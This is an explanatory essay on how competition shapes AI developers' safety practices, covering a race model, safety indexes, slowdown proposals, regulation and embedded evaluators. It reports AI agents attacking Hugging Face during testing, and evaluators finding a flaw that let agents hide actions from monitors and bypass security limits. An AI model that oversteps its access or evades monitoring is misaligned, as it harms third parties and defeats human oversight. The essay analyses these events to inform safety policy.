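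The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. The lack of verification is serious because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. This indicator measures whether a company agrees with the institute more than how carefully it works. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its way of developing models, which anyone can download and modify (NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

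Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that openness and worry are different things. In its 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. IBM is not known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, but it sells to large businesses that want to know what they are buying.

### Late and missing safety reports

Publication dates are a cruder measure, but they do not depend on a panel's judgement. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all promised to be open about how they handle severe risks. Their records in the first half of 2025 and shortly after were uneven.

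| Model | Release in 2025 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | About three weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None, because OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May | The same day |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | About six weeks later |

Because the reports came late, nobody outside the companies could check the tests while deciding whether to trust the models. The companies may still have run the tests. Google, for instance, said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it.

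Three of these four companies, all but Anthropic, released models before publishing the reports, even though their leaders had publicly warned of catastrophe. All four faced much the same market, so competition did not force every company to publish late. It may still have made it tempting for Google and xAI to do so, since they were trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta in 2025

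Comparing a company with its own past removes the differences between companies, such as who founded them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some recent models for dangerous capabilities, when it had previously given them several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. A week-long test would miss such capabilities unless testers had become much faster. OpenAI said that they had, partly through automation.

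Google and Meta were moving people and attention from research to products around the same time. In February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff that the final race to AGI was under way and complained about filters, saying Google could not "keep building nanny products". In May, CNBC reported that Meta had given its research laboratory lower priority than its product teams, and NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks of product changes. Meta said that people would still review new and complicated cases. Moving staff to products does not by itself make a company less safe, since safeguards are part of a product too. Brin's complaint and Meta's plan to automate reviews are more directly related to safety.

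Competition seems to have changed practice, but attitudes changed too. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". If competition changed what OpenAI's leaders believed, or at least what they were willing to say, then attitude and competition are not separate causes.

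OpenAI's practice has worsened in some respects, but in the 2026 index it led the area that covers testing because it ran a broader range of evaluations and used more varied outside testers. The Future of Life Institute also found, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios observed in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

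Pressure that every company feels cannot by itself explain why Anthropic published on time and xAI did not, so differences in attitudes, money or skill must account for some of the gap. But when four companies with different leaders all relax the same kind of promise, a shared cause such as competition is more likely than four separate changes in attitude.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition could push even worried developers into taking risks. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. If µ is small, the teams have similar abilities, and taking fewer precautions is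 the main way to get ahead.

The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values the outcomes as follows:

- its own safe success is worth 1
- a rival's safe success is worth 1 − *e*
- a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it

The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

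They looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so the gain is *se*ε/µ. But the team wins one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous when it does, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

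*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. The model's other formulas give these results:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 0.5 | 90% | 92% | 92% |
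| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to take the precautions that would make a win safe. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins when there are many teams. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

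The more surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay in front, while a team that does not know where it stands has a reason to be careful, because it might already be ahead.

### When a team's own fear makes a difference

Enmity depends on how a team ranks three outcomes. If it values its own success at *W*, a rival's success at *R* and a disaster at *D*, then

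*e* = (*W* − *R*)/(*W* − *D*)

A team with *W* = 1, *R* = 0 and *D* = 0 has an enmity of 1. If it comes to fear disaster more and lowers *D* to −1, its enmity falls to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also applies to teams with different enmities.

Suppose only one of the two teams with µ = 0.5 comes to fear disaster this much, and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The worried team raises its safety from 25% to about 39%. Its rival fears disaster no more than before, but raises its safety to about 34% because it is now more likely to win and has more to lose from a disaster. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 64%, but the worried team's chance of winning also falls, from 50% to about 40%.

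Now suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.5 and the runner-up's is 0.4. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − 0.1, and will do so only if it prefers building an AI that risky to letting the leader win. The leader's highest sustainable safety is therefore its lead divided by the *runner-up's* enmity. With a fully hostile runner-up, that is 0.1/1, or 10%. If the leader becomes twice as afraid of disaster, its safety stays at 10%, but if the runner-up does, the leader can raise its safety to 20%.

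The leader's fear would matter if the leader could leave the race for good, but the model does not allow this. With only two teams, the leader's exit would leave the rival with nobody to beat and no reason to cut safety. A leader with an enmity of 0.5 would value the rival's safe success at 0.5, five times its own expected payoff from racing. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI follows this logic. But the logic fails if a third company takes the leader's place.

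The formula for enmity also suggests why Musk's worry might not have made xAI careful. Fear of disaster lowers enmity, but fear of a rival's victory raises it. If the team that put *D* at −1 also put *R* at −1, its enmity would return to 1. Musk has long accused OpenAI of betraying its mission, and Amodei fears that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Even when sincere, such fears give developers a reason to race.

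### Why real companies may do better

Real companies compete repeatedly rather than in a single race with one winner. They release models every few months, and several sell similar products at once, so a company that loses one round can win the next. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* also objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work at all. For example, precautions against an agent deleting a customer's files also make the agent a better product, so *c* and *s* overlap.

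Customers and staff can reward safety too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

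The model can include such rewards. Suppose that customers and recruits give each team a benefit during the race worth 0.2, or a fifth of the value of winning, for total safety, and proportionately less for partial safety. If neither team knows its own or the other's capability, two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 0.5 each choose 35% safety instead of 25%, and the risk falls only from 75% to 65%. Customers and recruits can also reward only the safety they can see, and the index has the same problem.

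Amodei is a chief executive explaining his own strategy. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think the company wants to hear about. He also thinks that even the best current practice is far from good enough, so getting other companies to match it would not justify speeding up the race.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives companies a reason to be careful, much as the prospect of lost output gave Hausman's nuclear companies a reason to prevent shutdowns. If courts made developers pay for damage caused by their agents, cutting safety would cost them money even when it helped them win the race. But liability does less to prevent the worst disasters, because a court can't take more from a company than it owns, and there might be no survivors to bring a case.

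### How to slow down without losing the lead

Companies now propose rules for everyone, so that no single company loses its position by being cautious. In the race model, if such a rule required every team to keep at least 90% safety, the most capable team would still win, and the chance of disaster with two teams would fall from 75% to 10%.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of new AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak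 to teach researchers much about the problem.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first alone. This step makes the others easier, because a company is more likely to keep to a shared limit if it trusts outsiders to notice when a rival breaks it. It also need not cause the harm that information does in the race model, as long as evaluators tell companies about their rivals' safety but not their capabilities.

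In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people in control. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. As Zvi notes, he did not explain how Anthropic would find that out.

US antitrust law might also prevent companies from agreeing on a slower pace, as Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel, even when their purpose is safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

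Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more specific proposal on 22 November. Developers would commit not to cross common limits until researchers could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard (The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p* each time, then

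perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, so he wants a limit in place before monitoring falls behind.

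Evaluators could measure perplexity, but the result depends on the text they use, and a developer could lower it by training on similar text. Perplexity also captures little of what a model learns afterwards through trial and error, the way many agents acquire their skills. Pachocki may have mentioned other measurements to cover this. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply.

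The leading company would give up more under his proposal than under shared safety standards, because a fixed limit would make it wait while the others catch up, whereas shared standards would slow everyone and preserve its lead. Altman nevertheless endorsed the idea and connected it to the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September (Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*).

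### "As fast as we can"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News in September that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He also put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Only weeks earlier, he had said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Limits on AI development would slow Nvidia's chip sales, which is a reason to treat his estimate with caution but does not refute it.

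Huang's distinction between fast development and careless release is sound for a product that can't do harm until customers have it. Musk made a related point when he backed Amodei, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). But agents still in testing attacked Hugging Face, which is evidence against relying on careful release to prevent harm.

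Other critics doubt the motives behind the proposals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei called for in an earlier policy essay, so the rules would remove his smaller competitors. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. That objection has some basis, because Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China. A rule can favour the company that proposes it and still reduce the danger, but rivals who think it unfair are less likely to accept it.

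It is also hard to tell whether a company that calls for a slowdown means it. Pachocki first called for one on 6 September. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day OpenAI reported that agents did 3.1 workdays of research for every workday by a person. In the race model, a sincere team that cannot slow down alone and a team that only wants to look responsible would both ask for common limits and keep racing until they got them.

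The steps a company takes without waiting for rivals are more informative. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access, although Zvi reports that they get less than employees have.

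## Can laws and outside inspectors change a company's safety culture?

A government can order a company to install a safeguard, but not to have staff who take an odd test result seriously. Regulators of nuclear plants and airlines have therefore tried to influence attitudes indirectly, by asking for practices that usually accompany a good safety culture and sending people to observe work on site. The European Union and several US states have begun to take a similar approach to AI developers. Experiments in other industries suggest that outside inspection can improve safety, but that inspectors report less honestly when the companies they inspect choose and pay them.

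### A "healthy risk culture" in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are severe, large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to do this. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose another way. However, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from them or recall a model.

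Measure 8.3 of the code's safety chapter commits companies to promoting "a healthy risk culture", in which the people who manage systemic risks take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The code gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
3. Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
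4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
5. Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against workers who inform the authorities about risks.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also expects formal structures that assign responsibility for risks. Measure 8.3 concerns how people behave inside those structures, which is harder to check. A company could satisfy the sixth indicator with one email a year. The fifth is harder to fake because it requires channels that are "used and responded to appropriately", according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Linden, the invented company that dismissed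 its tester's result, would have lacked both the second and the fifth.

But these are examples of a healthy culture, not duties, so a company that lacks one of them has not necessarily broken its commitment. Signing the code is also weak evidence that a company cares about safety. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025 and still got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

### What nuclear and aviation regulators ask for

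The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2011 policy statement on safety culture defined nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff together commit to "emphasize safety over competing goals". It listed nine traits, including a questioning attitude, continuous learning and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. Several of these traits resemble the EU's indicators, but the EU code calls for balance rather than putting safety ahead of other goals.

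The policy statement is not a regulation, so the NRC cannot fine a plant for lacking a questioning attitude. Instead, inspectors work permanently at every nuclear power plant, and when they find a fault, they record whether a weakness in, for example, decision-making or problem reporting contributed to it. If a plant's performance falls far enough, the NRC expects an independent assessment of its safety culture. This gives inspectors evidence about a plant's culture before a disaster, which investigators at Chernobyl lacked.

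Aviation regulators have gone further and made some of the practices compulsory. Since 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required US airlines to run a safety management system, and in 2024 it extended the rule to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers. These companies must look for hazards, control them and check that the controls work. They must also name one executive accountable for the system and let employees report hazards confidentially.

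Boeing already had a voluntary system of this kind. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the 737 MAX crashes reported that Boeing's procedures followed the official model but were complex, kept changing and confused employees. It also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. A company can evidently have the required system on paper without the safety culture that regulators hoped it would produce.

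### Disclosure laws, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord

US states have mostly regulated what AI developers disclose. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was spending more than that every two days to search its old records for incidents.

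SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable. This gives the company a reason to keep them, but also to promise less or write vaguely. In February 2026, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. A vague phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" makes such an accusation hard to prove.

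The reporting duty also has a gap, because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in by AI agents that hurts nobody, like the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, might count only if the agents also deceived their developer in a way that clearly increased the risk of catastrophe. Near misses like those of May and June 2026 would usually go unreported outside the company.

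New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and incident reports. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, making it the first US state law to require someone outside the company to check what the company has written.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on Hugging Face on a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major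 developer had identified.

Bonta has an interest in describing the attack as foreseeable, and no court has yet tested his claim. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and its staff to testify. This one could show why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to strengthen internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. These commitments resemble the duties in a safety management system, but no regulator can penalise a company that ignores them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but argued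 that even one company breaking voluntary promises could endanger the public.

### Evaluators inside the building

Embedded evaluators are AI's closest equivalent to the NRC's inspectors, except that the companies invite them and set the terms. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had already spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its internal agents, and published the results in March 2026. Anthropic had thus allowed some outside scrutiny before the summer's incidents made it hard to refuse.

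OpenAI's pilot began on 21 July, the day it told the public about the attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

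OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a subject missing from the summary involved secret, harmless or embarrassing information. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

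Later agreements gave evaluators more freedom to publish, though not always more access.

| | OpenAI's pilot | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Announced 15 October 2026 | Announced 16 November 2026, for four months |
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
| Limits on access | An escort on site, and devices that could not leave the premises | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons, and approves which staff they interview |
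| Publication | OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions | Anthropic has no veto and can require only narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's staff at Anthropic have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic also plans weaker tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological dangers, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

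Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). A bank cannot choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people will struggle even to read everything a frontier developer produces. His company sells security services, which may give him an interest in making this criticism, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point about the volume of reading, since the investigators had to use an AI model for most of it.

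METR's independence is also in dispute. It says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, but the companies give it free access to their models, and some of its staff used to work for them. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Most people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them have worked for a developer, so some ties between inspectors and developers are hard to avoid.

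### Choosing whom the inspectors meet

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that many safety researchers thought fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

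Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the terms comes largely from the announcements.

When assessors study a company's culture, it matters a great deal who chooses the interviewees. Suppose that 10 of the 200 people in a department know about a serious fault. Assessors who interview 20 people at random have a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If they must pick their 20 at random from 50 people the company has approved, and only one of those 50 knows about the fault, the chance falls to 40%, even if everybody answers honestly.

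Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a useful exception that lets Apollo report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Employees may still be cautious, because one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had been its technical contact for METR.

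*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge a particular system. In January 2026, the paper described this level as the best current practice and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends that the most advanced companies reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

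METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than to the first. OpenAI's pilot covered one monitoring system, so it could reveal little about how the company makes decisions. Publishing the level of each audit would let readers see this without comparing contracts. The paper also recommends that audit findings expire once the facts behind them change, since a new model or a reorganisation can make a conclusion out of date within weeks.

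### Do rules produce safety or paperwork?

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits easily become rituals. Inspecting an organisation's work directly is expensive, so auditors often check its systems for controlling that work instead. The organisation then learns to produce records that are easy to check. An auditor might confirm that an AI company held a risk meeting before every release without learning whether anyone at the meeting could have stopped the release. Power also observed that when audits fail, people tend to demand more audits.

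The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a related problem, symbolic compliance, in *Working Law* (2016). US civil rights laws banned discrimination but did not make clear what employers had to do about it. Employers responded by creating policies, special offices and complaint procedures. Courts gradually began to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers helped decide what obeying the law meant.

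Something similar may be happening with safety frameworks. Developers first wrote them voluntarily, and SB 53 and the EU code now require or expect them. If judges and regulators come to accept a well-written framework as proof of care, companies will have little reason to go further. Kroll and colleagues warn against trying to install a culture like software, and their warning applies to legislators as well as managers.

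The usual reply is that outside pressure has produced more than paperwork. US nuclear companies founded INPO, their peer inspection body, only after the Three Mile Island accident exposed them to public anger and the threat of much tighter regulation. But such pressure may not last. In November 2026, California joined other states in opposing NRC plans to relax its oversight of reactors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration’s Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry* (2026).

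Better evidence comes from California, where the workplace safety agency randomly chose some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not pick. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards, and the injuries cost 26% less. Because the selection was random, the inspections probably caused the difference. But the researchers counted ordinary injuries, and the companies may have repaired machines without changing their attitudes.

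Another experiment tested what happens when companies choose their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't, and the plants reduced their pollution.

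AI auditors have no instrument as simple as a pollution meter, so repeating their measurements would be harder, but the lesson about payment probably applies to them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends finding ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. It also recommends a public body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that supervises accountants of US listed companies.

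### Anthropic's draft bill

Who should choose the inspectors and who should be able to act on their findings were central questions in a dispute over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. Politico revealed the bill on 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

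Under a draft bill that Anthropic pitched to US lawmakers, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Only the Commerce Department could block the model, and it would need a federal judge's order. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and incident reports. That would have removed much of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier because, it said, AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's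 AI law*).

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his objection that officials would have to explain why only blocking a model would prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. These requirements would put a heavy burden of proof on officials who want to stop a model. A nuclear company, by contrast, must satisfy the NRC before it can run a reactor.

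Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, and criticised the lack of government licences for evaluators. Without licences, he argued, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit, a concern the Gujarat experiment supports.

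Critics also saw the draft as evidence of Anthropic's attitudes. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought it looked like business interests had won out over the company's stated concerns. Another explanation is that Anthropic feared a power to stop models would be abused for political reasons. The Pentagon had banned the company in February 2026, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That fear could explain the demand for a judge, but not why the draft would override the states' disclosure rules.

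Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained those rules as part of a bargain, because some members of Congress would not support a bill that left every state free to regulate. He said the company wanted any override of state law to be narrow, had taken the damage threshold from California law, and wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him at length and rejects most of this, but accepts that one provision was a big improvement. That provision would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

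Within days Anthropic agreed to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Amodei published principles that met several of the objections. Under these principles, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The authorities could also block training when a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, which would move some of the burden of proof back to the developer. The critics had changed Anthropic's public position in about six weeks, though Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

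Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing this delay to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days.
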